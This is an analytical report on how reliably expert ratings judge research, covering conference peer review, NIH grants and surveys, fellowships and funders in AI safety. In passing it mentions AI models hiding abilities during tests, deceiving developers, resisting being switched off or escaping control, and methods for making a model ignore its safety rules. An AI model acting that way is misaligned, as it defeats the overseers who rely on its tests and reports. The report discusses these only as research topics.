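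Noise in this model is relative to how much papers differ, so it can rise even when reviewers disagree no more than before. This happened from 2023 to 2025, while the review form and rating scale stayed the same. The variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. As a result, the correlation between two recorded ratings fell from 0.24 to 0.19. It would have risen to 0.26 if papers had stayed as varied as in 2023.

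Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent of all ratings, while the share of low ratings barely changed. Average papers may have made up more of the new submissions, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give an 8, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, a good safety paper is now more likely to score near the acceptance cutoff, where the choice of reviewers matters most.

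### What changes after the first round

ICLR reviewers can revise their ratings after reading the rebuttal and the other reviews. Among papers that reached a decision in 2025, they raised 30 per cent of ratings and lowered 1.5 per cent. They were more likely to raise a rating if it was below the paper's other ratings. The correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33.

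Reviewers may have changed their ratings because they learned something, or they may have moved towards their colleagues' ratings. To isolate the effect of moving towards colleagues, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated first-round ratings and changed each one as a real rating had changed. They drew the real rating at random from those that started at the same level and were about as far from their paper's other ratings. The simulated changes depend only on the scores, so they contain no new information about the papers.

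Agreement still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase, but selection got worse. The share of selected papers that were truly in the top 32 per cent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent. About a third of the papers added to the list belonged there, compared with half of the papers they replaced.

Selection did not improve, which is unsurprising because the plain average in this model already uses nearly all the information in the ratings. The replay shows that a large rise in agreement is poor evidence of better judgment, and the tiny rise in agreement between the two NeurIPS committees supports the same conclusion. The replay does not show that real rebuttals do harm, because it leaves out their purpose, which is to correct reviewers' mistakes.

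A single unconvinced reviewer can matter a lot. About three in ten of the decided papers had one rating well below the others. In 2025, ICLR accepted 53 per cent of such papers when that reviewer raised the rating and 19 per cent when they did not. The records do not show whether the raised ratings caused the acceptances, but a safety paper runs this risk if one of its reviewers does not see why its problem matters.

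More reviews would help only a little. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round for 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November, at three hours per review. Returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 working years. In the simulation, this raises the share of accepted papers that belong on the list from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent. On a list of about 13,000 papers, that is roughly 300 better choices, or one for every 110 or so extra reviews.

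They propose a different design, in which twenty authors of other submissions rank short summaries of each paper and only the top-ranked papers get full reviews. In simulations that accept a quarter of papers, this finds 76 per cent of the best quarter, compared with 57 per cent for three full reviews, and takes less expert time. But it assumes that someone reading a summary judges about as well as someone reading the whole paper, which nobody has tested here. That seems doubtful for safety papers whose value depends on whether an experiment supports the paper's claim.

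### Final scores show no clear decline

In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) analysed the final scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and found no clear decline in reviewer agreement. The estimated share of variation in scores that came from differences between papers ranged from 0.38 to 0.58, with no significant trend.

Huang also simulated how often two committees would reach opposite decisions. With two reviewers on each committee, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. These were mostly weak papers that both committees would have rejected, and authors withdrew more of them each year, so the remaining papers were harder to judge.

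The two analyses are consistent. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores from 2018 to 2025. The decline appears in the first round, before reviewers have had much chance to influence each other. The worst year in Arbuzov's simulations comes after Huang's data end.

Final scores probably make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. It predicted that committees of four would disagree on 21.9 per cent of papers, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6 per cent. With the reliability set at 0.2, the prediction rose to 25.6 per cent. Some of the gap may instead arise because area chairs do not follow the scores exactly when making decisions.

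A weakness of the first-round data is that the ratings were not all recorded at the same stage. In 2023 the estimated correlation between two readings rose from 0.27 to 0.31 within about two weeks of the reviews' release. The 2027 ratings date from early in the discussion, so they are not strictly comparable with those from earlier years. The figures for 2023 to 2025 are firmer because they come from close to the release date, and they are good evidence that first readings now separate ICLR papers less well. Whether ICLR's decisions have also become less reliable is still unknown, and a two-committee experiment there would be the best way to find out.

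### Scores from different research areas

Safety papers compete with papers from many other areas, and papers with similar scores can have different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared acceptance rates by topic for 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 53 per cent in the five most successful topics and 7 per cent in the five least successful.

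That eightfold difference compares the extremes of 55 topics and mixes several years. In 2026 alone, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics at the same score was about 6 percentage points. Chance could account for much of this, because the median gap would also be about 6 points if every topic had 50 papers at that score and a true acceptance rate of 30 per cent. Tests of all the topics together give moderate evidence of an effect beyond chance, with p-values between 0.005 and 0.03. The typical effect of topic is probably real but modest.

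Xu and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers in some areas score more harshly or whether chairs use information that the scores leave out. Rescaling the scores to the same average and spread in every area still left 79 per cent of the spread in acceptance rates, so a simple correction for harsh scoring is not enough.

The figures do not separate out safety or alignment. The nearest category, a "Societal/Fairness" label that ICLR used only in 2024, was among the most disadvantaged, though unclear definitions may partly explain that. A funder should not assume that a 5 for an interpretability paper and a 5 for a paper on societal risks mean the same thing. If different reviewers cover the two areas, having both groups score a few of the same papers would show how far their standards differ.

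### Checklists

Reviewers may also disagree because they notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. It estimated that one reviewer raises about 6 per cent of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. Only a third of the points made by one committee were also made by the other. An AI model classified 18 per cent of the criticisms it could check as plainly contradicted by the published paper, although authors may have fixed some of those problems after review.

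Liu and colleagues used AI to turn past criticisms into a checklist of about 100 questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with adequate alternatives. They kept only questions that a reviewer could answer from the paper itself. They tested the checklist on simulated reviewers, AI models that each focused on a narrow set of concerns. The target was the average score that nearly fifty such reviewers gave without a checklist.

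For a committee of three, the checklist cut the average squared error by 58 per cent on NeurIPS papers and 21 per cent on ICLR papers. It made scores more alike but also shifted them away from the target. Adding reviewers reduces random error but not a shift they all share, so the checklist helped small committees most. Committees without it became as accurate as those with it at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR.

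The simulated reviewers are designed to overlook things, which favours checklists. A small human study was also encouraging. Twenty people each ranked two sets of three papers, one set with a checklist that an AI model had already filled in. Judged against the NeurIPS order, they put 22 per cent of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48 per cent without it. The study did not test a blank checklist, so the AI's answers may have helped more than the questions did.

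A checklist learned from general machine learning reviews could help reviewers of safety papers catch missing comparisons or unsupported claims. It would not help them judge whether the work addresses an important risk, because they can seldom determine that from the paper alone. Reviewers who concentrate on the checklist might give that question less weight. A safety panel could use a short checklist for methods and ask each judge to score the importance of the problem separately.

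## Ratings of AI safety research by its own experts

No funder, fellowship or hackathon in AI safety appears to have published a single-rater reliability for its own ratings. The direct evidence is one survey with 53 respondents, two experiments with six people each, a fellowship's records and some opinion polls. This is far less than the tens of thousands of reviews behind the figures for grants and conferences. It is more useful for identifying what safety experts disagree about than for measuring how much they disagree.

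### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, report the largest set of ratings, which they collected for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical safety and security research into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 did so. Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise, then said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

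- Importance: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues calculated a "promise" score for each area by multiplying its average importance by its average tractability. The highest score, 21.25 out of a possible 25, went to forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow. Securing access to AI systems had one of the highest importance scores (4.75) but ranked 44th for promise, because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

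The 53 people made 546 assessments, about ten each but only about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had two or fewer ratings on either question. These included tests of whether AI can automate AI research and every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Someone who sees only the ranking could think these areas were unpopular, when in fact few people had rated them.

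Of the 76 ranked areas, 29 had only three or four importance ratings, including six of the top ten and seven of the bottom ten. Averages of few ratings vary more by chance, so they are more likely to land near the top or bottom of a ranking. This is a good reason to pull them toward the mean before ranking the areas.

The survey gives no reliability figure, but its results allow a rough estimate. Across the 76 areas, the average importance scores have a variance of 0.44. Part of that is error, since each average comes from a handful of people. If individual scores for the same area typically have a variance of 1, error contributes about 0.19 and real differences between areas the other 0.25. Single-rater reliability is then

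r = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

The typical variance of 1 is an assumption, because O'Brien and colleagues give variances for only 15 areas. Raising the variance from 0.7 to 1.5 would lower r from about 0.3 to 0.1. These values of r are close to the usual figure for grant review, which is a little discouraging, because whole research areas ought to differ from one another more than competing proposals do, which should raise r.

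The next table shows the five areas on which respondents agreed most, followed by the five on which they agreed least.

| Research area | Raters | Variance of importance scores | Variance of tractability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 16 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 6–7 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 7–8 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
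| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Tamper-proofing hardware | 7 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 5 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| Datacentre security | 7 | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 6–7 | 2.95 | 2.17 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 2.63 | 2.97 |

Scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would have a variance of 2, so the experts' scores for the last three areas were more spread out than random answers would typically be. Interpretability is in both halves of the table. Respondents agreed that checking whether its methods work is worthwhile, but they disagreed about feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

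The most disputed area is designing AI systems that could be mathematically proven safe. Twelve people rated its importance, and only two sets of scores fit the published average (3.92) and variance. In both sets, seven or eight people gave it a 5 and three or four gave it a 1 or a 2, so almost nobody gave a score close to the average. Depending on which set is right, between one in eight and one in four panels of three drawn from the twelve would have a majority who scored it 1 or 2.

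### Raters who choose what to rate

Letting people rate only what they know keeps out uninformed guesses, but then different people rate each area. People also tend to work on problems they consider important. The survey's invitation list began with first authors whose papers O'Brien and colleagues had picked as examples of each area, so the raters probably included enthusiasts.

Suppose specialists score the importance of their own area one point higher than other safety researchers would. If only specialists rate each area, every average rises by a point and the ranking stays the same. But if only specialists rate one area and outsiders make up half the raters of another, the first gains half a point on the second only because of who rated them. An extra half point would have lifted research on how fine-tuning changes a model from 28th place to 17th.

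Respondents also chose whole categories to rate, so one small group could raise or lower the scores of several areas together. About seven people rated the areas on interactions between AI agents, and all of those areas finished in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of growing concern about such systems, but it could equally reflect the enthusiasm of seven people who had chosen the topic. Specialists don't always favour their own subject, though. The three or so people who rated the general theory of deep learning gave it the three lowest promise scores in the survey.

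Because the replies were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own areas, and they suggest asking respondents for their field next time. Also asking each person to rate a few areas outside their field would show how much higher specialists rate an area than other respondents do.

### Six researchers compare nine grants

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had six researchers from the effective altruism movement compare 15 pieces of writing, from a forum comment to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Participants said how many times more valuable one piece was than another, rather than giving each a score. They put the pieces in similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much the values differed. One participant's values spanned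 a factor of about 100,000 and another's a factor of several trillion.

Participants also contradicted themselves. One person's step-by-step comparisons implied that one piece of research was worth 400 times as much as another, but that person said 33 times when comparing the two directly. A participant who was taking particular care to be consistent gave comparisons that implied a factor of 10 between two pieces when combined one way and 50,000 when combined another way.

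Later that year, for Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers judged nine grants made by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. The grants ranged from $100,000 to over $1.1 million. Participants estimated how much difference each had made, with four years' hindsight, and used two methods:

- They compared pairs of grants directly, as in the earlier experiment.
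- They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a larger unit, a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Participants gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true value. In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. If each range had had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, as intended, this would have happened at most one time in five, because at least one of two ranges that don't overlap must be wrong. Much of the disagreement between participants evidently came from individuals giving inconsistent answers, although the two question formats may also have pushed answers in different directions.

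Many participants attributed most of the total value to a single grant. One assigned 71 per cent to research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and 21 per cent to the next grant, which left 8 per cent for the other seven. If value really is this concentrated, missing the best grant loses more value than all the other mistakes in the ranking combined. A ten-point scale doesn't show this concentration, because few judges would treat a 9 as worth a hundred times as much as a 6.

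About a month after the first estimates, participants discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them. Their new estimates mostly agreed with each other. For the Oxford grant, the six ranges were 48 to 90, 41 to 124, 23 to 233, 20 to 180, −16 to 54 and 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlap from 48 to 54.

Sempere regards the convergence as a weak but positive sign of accuracy. Even that may be too generous, because wide ranges overlap easily, and one of these included the possibility that the grant had done harm while another included almost any value. Participants had also all received the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's opinions, and the one who missed the discussion read the notes before answering again. Discussion did not bring separate panels closer together in the NIH and Finnish experiments. Sempere suggests giving these grants to a second group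 to see whether it arrives at similar values.

### What researchers think of one another's directions

Larger surveys have covered broad research directions. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited mainly through the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, which are tests of what models can and will do. Practical methods for improving current models came next, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and theory came last. O'Brien's respondents also put evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom, so this broad ordering seems fairly stable, at least within overlapping communities.

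Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the community's views. Respondents predicted its ratings of research directions very accurately, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years, and they greatly overestimated how much the community values high intelligence.

Experts can predict their field's average rating of an approach well without agreeing with it. They may all know, for example, that two-thirds of their colleagues admire the approach and one-third think it useless. Still, the result suggests that small panels could easily also ask each judge what score the field as a whole would give. These predictions might come closer to the shared value than the judges' own scores do, though Berg and colleagues tested broad directions rather than individual proposals. The predictions would also be biased towards whatever is popular.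 Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular partly because they offer quick, prestigious progress.

The results of smaller polls depend heavily on who is invited. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers, and then readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, to rate their agreement with 14 statements on a scale from −5 to +5. One statement was that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2), while the readers leaned towards disagreement (−1.2).

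The panel's answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as if 14 people had picked points on the scale at random. Even if CaML had drawn the panel at random from a larger field, the 95 per cent interval for that field's average would run from about −0.6 to 3.0. But the panel was far from random, as a commenter pointed out that about half its members worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, and CaML conceded this. A panel with fewer such members might well have leaned the other way.

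### Records from a fellowship

The closest thing to repeat ratings comes from MATS, an AI safety fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. Reviewers score each fellow's research plan, and mentors separately rate the fellow. *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (MATS, 2026) reports rank correlations between the two ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive rounds, with 72 to 98 fellows in each. MATS describes the correlation as decreasing, but each figure is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so the decline could be chance. All three correlations are low, but they don't measure only disagreement between raters, because a good researcher can write a poor plan.

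MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the rankings that 25 mentors or mentoring teams gave their applicants with a central score that an AI model helped produce. The rank correlations ran from −0.60 to 0.88, and MATS concludes that mentors vary substantially in how closely they follow the central score. The correlations don't support that conclusion, because their standard deviation of 0.42 is about what chance alone would produce. Most mentors ranked ten applicants or fewer, and with samples this small, the standard deviation would be about 0.41 even if all the mentors followed the central score equally loosely.

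Separate analyses that pool mentors by field suggest that interpretability mentors put more weight on mathematics and research skill, while mentors who work on overseeing and controlling AI put more on software engineering and soft skills.

MATS also gave 393 applicants a test of research taste, in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* shows that the results had almost no correlation with the central score (0.03), yet the two predicted mentors' choices about equally well. An applicant ranked by a mentor outscored an applicant ranked by none 63 per cent of the time on the test and 62 per cent of the time on the central score. Two assessments can therefore be almost unrelated and both be of some use, as with the two judges, one of whom scored only importance and the other only method.

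However, people asked to score several qualities separately may not judge each one separately. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variance. Fellows who are good at one thing may really be good at the others, or mentors may give higher scores on everything to fellows they like. A panel that scores importance and method separately faces the same problem, and could reduce it by having different people score each.

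MATS has also gathered ratings that would allow a proper reliability estimate, but it published no measure of how much the advisers who gave them agreed. For its winter 2024–25 round, 12 advisers rated 87 mentor applicants, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10 and some who averaged between 5 and 7.

### Why safety research may be harder to rate

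Judges of AI safety research often disagree about where the danger lies. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control, and the other expects future systems to act as agents that may escape control. Safety researchers' average agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship, but the gap is large. Adding general machine learning experts to a safety panel is likely to change its average ratings and, for some proposals, its view of what the work is for.

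Safety researchers disagree among themselves about which safety research is valuable. A researcher who expects models to deceive their developers could value a method for detecting deception above all the other work being judged, while one who worries mainly about terrorists using AI may see little point in it. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety and other causes, report that some of them are excited by projects that others consider useless for reducing the danger from AI.

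Some safety work may also do harm. Understanding how models gain new abilities can help developers build stronger models, and one of O'Brien's respondents worried that this could cancel out the benefits of the survey's top-ranked area. The importance question had no way to record harm, so a person who thought an area would increase the danger could only give it a 1, the same score as someone who strongly doubted that it would help much. Sempere's participants could give negative values, but his usual way of combining estimates did not work when they did. The fund's managers say they often disagree about applications with both a large possible benefit and a large possible harm. Averaging scores helps little in such cases, because a middling result could mean that a project is mediocre or that it is either excellent or dangerous.

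Even if advanced AI turns out to be safe, it will be hard to tell whether a given piece of research helped or was unnecessary. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, distinguishes research that is good because it works from research that is good in the opinion of good researchers, and argues that only the second test is available for work on aligning superintelligent AI. This leaves open how to identify the good researchers.

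This applies to some kinds of safety research more than others. Researchers can test a tool for monitoring AI agents by checking whether it catches planted misbehaviour, which may be why O'Brien's respondents agreed so much about monitoring and evaluation. The fund's managers likewise seem to disagree less about technical research than about governance, outreach and forecasting, where the path to any benefit is less direct.

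### Facts, values and the scale

Two judges may give the same proposal a 3 and an 8 because they disagree about facts, such as whether advanced AI systems will resist being switched off. Even if nobody can settle that question yet, new evidence could bring their scores together.

Judges may instead disagree because they hold different values. A judge who gives heavy weight to the suffering of animals or digital minds will score some proposals differently from one who cares mainly about human survival, even if they agree on every prediction. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have a smaller dispute of this type over unusually high salary requests, where paying whatever good research is worth can conflict with fairness between grantees. A funder can decide whose values should count and choose judges accordingly, but if it only averages the scores, the result depends on who happened to be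 on the panel.

Judges may also mean different things by the same words and numbers. When CaML asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, some people compared the community's attention with the amount of suffering, and others compared it with the general public's attention. They could have agreed on all the facts and still given opposite answers. At MATS, mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive rounds. One mentor has described giving 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, while a reader of the results took those scores to be neutral. Clearer wording would help when judges interpret a question differently, and correcting for harshness would help when they use the rating scale differently.

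A panel could find out why its two judges disagree by asking them to score the proposal again under a shared assumption, such as that models in five years will hide their abilities during tests. If the scores now match, the judges had disagreed about that prediction. If the scores still differ, and the same judge also scores every other proposal lower, the two probably use the scale differently. Otherwise, they may differ in their values or in their opinion of the method, and the quickest way to find out is to ask them for their reasons.

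## Whether expert ratings predict what research turns out to be worth

Ratings are only useful to a funder if the work that judges rate higher turns out better. To test this, researchers correlate the scores a panel gave before the work began with a measure of how the work turned out some years later. This correlation is called predictive validity.

### Missing outcomes

Expert ratings are hard to check against results, mainly because rejected projects often never happen. The foundation with thirty proposals funds five, so it can compare scores with results only for those five. All five scored highly, so range restriction lowers the measured validity, just as it lowered reliability on the shortlist.

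Suppose the foundation chooses on scores alone and outcomes rise with scores in a straight line. Let c be the correlation between scores and outcomes across all proposals. Let k be the standard deviation of the winners' scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation among the winners is then

kc / √(1 − c² + k²c²)

If scores follow a bell curve, k is about 0.45 for the top sixth. In the earlier example, the average of three judges correlated with real worth at 0.33, which falls to about 0.15 among the winners. A study would need about 70 proposals to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33. To detect 0.15 it would need more than 300, which would take over sixty rounds at five winners a round.

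Following up rejected applicants who found money elsewhere helps test a panel's ratings, but this group includes only people whom another funder chose to support. Comparing winners with applicants who got no money is a worse test, because a grant improves a researcher's output even if the panel chose at random.

### The dispute over NIH scores

Li and Agha (2015) ran the largest test, using 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives applications percentile scores from 0 to 100, where 0 is best. Among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, a score about ten points worse went with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents that built on the work, after controlling for differences in the applicants' records. When the study did not control for past publications, the gap in citations was nearly 20 per cent. Publication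 records, which anyone could look up, therefore explain part of the reviewers' ability to predict citations, but most of it came from something else.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better and found that scores explained about 1 per cent of the variance in citations. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

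Both findings can be true, because one concerns averages and the other individual grants. In Fang's data, each percentile point of worse score was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. Two large groups of grants ten points apart would therefore differ by about 96 citations per grant, a third of the full dataset's average of 291. But the standard deviation among grants with similar scores was about 600, because a few grants were cited far more than the rest. The scores are therefore useful to a funder with thousands of grants, but of very little use to a panel choosing between two strong proposals.

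Range restriction also weakens the measured correlation. Explaining 1 per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. The standard deviation of scores among the grants Fang studied was 5.6 points, compared with about 29 for all applications, since percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Correcting for this difference gives a correlation of about 0.4 across all applications. That is probably too high, because if citations kept falling by 9.6 per percentile point, they would reach zero before the 50th percentile. Nobody can measure the real figure, since NIH never funded most of the weaker applications.

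Fang and colleagues go further and conclude that scores between 3 and 20 don't distinguish better grants from worse ones. Their evidence is that, from 3 upwards, grants with a given score never had significantly more citations than grants at every poorer score. But a slow, steady decline in citations would fail this test, because grants scoring 3 would need significantly more citations than grants scoring 4. Li and Agha found that citations fell as scores worsened all the way to the 50th percentile, most steeply among the best scores. The claim about scores from 3 to 20 looks too strong, though the point about individual decisions stands.

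Fang and colleagues also suggest that part of the correlation is unrelated to reviewers' judgment. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding became more competitive, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. This can't explain Li and Agha's result, because they compared grants from the same year. Fang and colleagues' second suggestion, which is harder to dismiss, is that NIH sometimes funds applications with scores worse than its usual cutoff but often cuts their budgets, which could lower their output.

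These exceptions can also make reviewers seem worse at prediction than they are. Among the roughly 1 per cent of funded grants that scored worse than 50, Li and Agha found that worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff presumably had good reasons to fund those applications despite their scores, so the funded applications were not typical of those with such scores. A safety funder whose staff overrule the panel will have the same problem when it checks how its low-scoring grants turned out.

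### Carrying out ideas whatever their ratings

Some AI experiments need few enough resources that researchers can run them regardless of how judges rated them, which avoids the problem of missing outcomes. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), for example, had AI systems attempt every experiment that a set of AI agents proposed, including the ones the agents ranked last. Two studies with human judges also had results for the ideas that the judges liked least.

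In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. They asked the experts which method in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair. All of them had published on the topic or read widely about it.

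| Who predicted | Correct, out of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert in each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| AI model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts' majority vote did no better than chance. With only 45 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for their accuracy runs from about 35 to 63 per cent, so they may have had some skill, and the model's lead of seven pairs could be luck. There is better evidence of the model's ability from a set of 1,585 pairs, on which it was right 77 per cent of the time.

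Wen and colleagues treat the best experts' score of 60 per cent as a ceiling on human performance, but they chose those experts by their answers to the same questions. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would average about 69 per cent right. The experts also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Each sided with the majority 75 per cent of the time, but coin-tossers would do so 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

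Predicting which of two methods would score higher was a hard test in one respect, because most methods that reach a published comparison have some merit. It was also a narrow test, because an expert may be good at recognising which problems matter and still be unable to make that prediction.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested judgments of whole research ideas. In an earlier study, NLP experts had rated ideas from other experts and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which, and had preferred the AI's. In the new study, 43 researchers each chose a topic and were randomly assigned one of these ideas to carry out. They spent an average of 103 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored each project out of 10, with four or five reviews per project.

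| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before the work was done, and lower afterward. With 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead could be chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores almost certainly was not. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the study provides little evidence about the quality of AI ideas now and is more useful as evidence about the judges.

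Before the experiments, many raters assumed they would succeed. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if its experiments worked, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, nearly all reviewers took the results into account, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few had mentioned earlier. Six AI ideas called for evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

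The raters seem to have shared this mistake, so averaging more raters' scores would only have made the AI ideas' lead look more certain. A panel could guard against it by asking each judge separately how likely the main experiment is to work and how valuable the result would be if it did.

Si and colleagues also found that an idea's scores before and after it was carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI-generated ideas, the correlation for excitement was negative. The study covered only 19 human ideas and 24 AI-generated ones, so each correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. The later scores are also opinions, in this case of short papers written by people carrying out someone else's idea. Only six of the projects were about safety, too few to analyse separately.

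### Looking back at safety grants

Safety funders have published much less about how their grants turned out. Sempere, who ran the two comparison experiments, reviewed 23 grants worth about $800,000 at least two years after the Long-Term Future Fund made them (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, 2021). Six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected, three less well, and three had failed. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. Depending on how those six turned out, between 48 and 74 per cent of the grants met or exceeded expectations.

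Sempere worked alone, relied mainly on brief web searches and left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished or hard-to-find work. Sempere also judged each grant mainly against its stated purpose, so a modest project that achieved its aim could count as more successful than an ambitious one that got halfway.

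More fundamentally, the review did not compare outcomes with the managers' original ratings or with what rejected applicants went on to do. Rejected projects might have met expectations just as often, so the success rate can't show whether the managers chose well. The clearest pattern was that grantees who had already done similar work did better, and a funder can check an applicant's past work without a panel.

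Many outcomes are unseen. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4 per cent of applications, which implies it turned down roughly 550. Another 52 grantees asked not to appear in public reports, so an outside reviewer would miss them too. The fund later commissioned more retrospective work but was unhappy with the results.

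Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts money to grant as they see fit, has looked back at its early safety grants. Its *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues mainly that a few successes can prove the programme's value, because a small share of grants produces most of the benefit. The leading example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure develops inside models during training. Timaeus got its first $143,000 through Manifund in 2023. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* lists the group's later grants, including $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In 2026 Timaeus merged into an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million.

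One very large success can justify the cost of a whole programme, but it is weak evidence that the experts choose well, because a funder that made enough grants at random would also have a success. For stronger evidence, Manifund would need to report the results of all its early grants, and preferably of some projects its experts turned down. It is also unclear how much difference the first grant made. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* concedes that Timaeus would probably have found other money, though months later.

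Open Philanthropy's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 743 predictions its staff had made about grants, such as whether a grantee would reach a milestone within a year. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The staff scored 0.217, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

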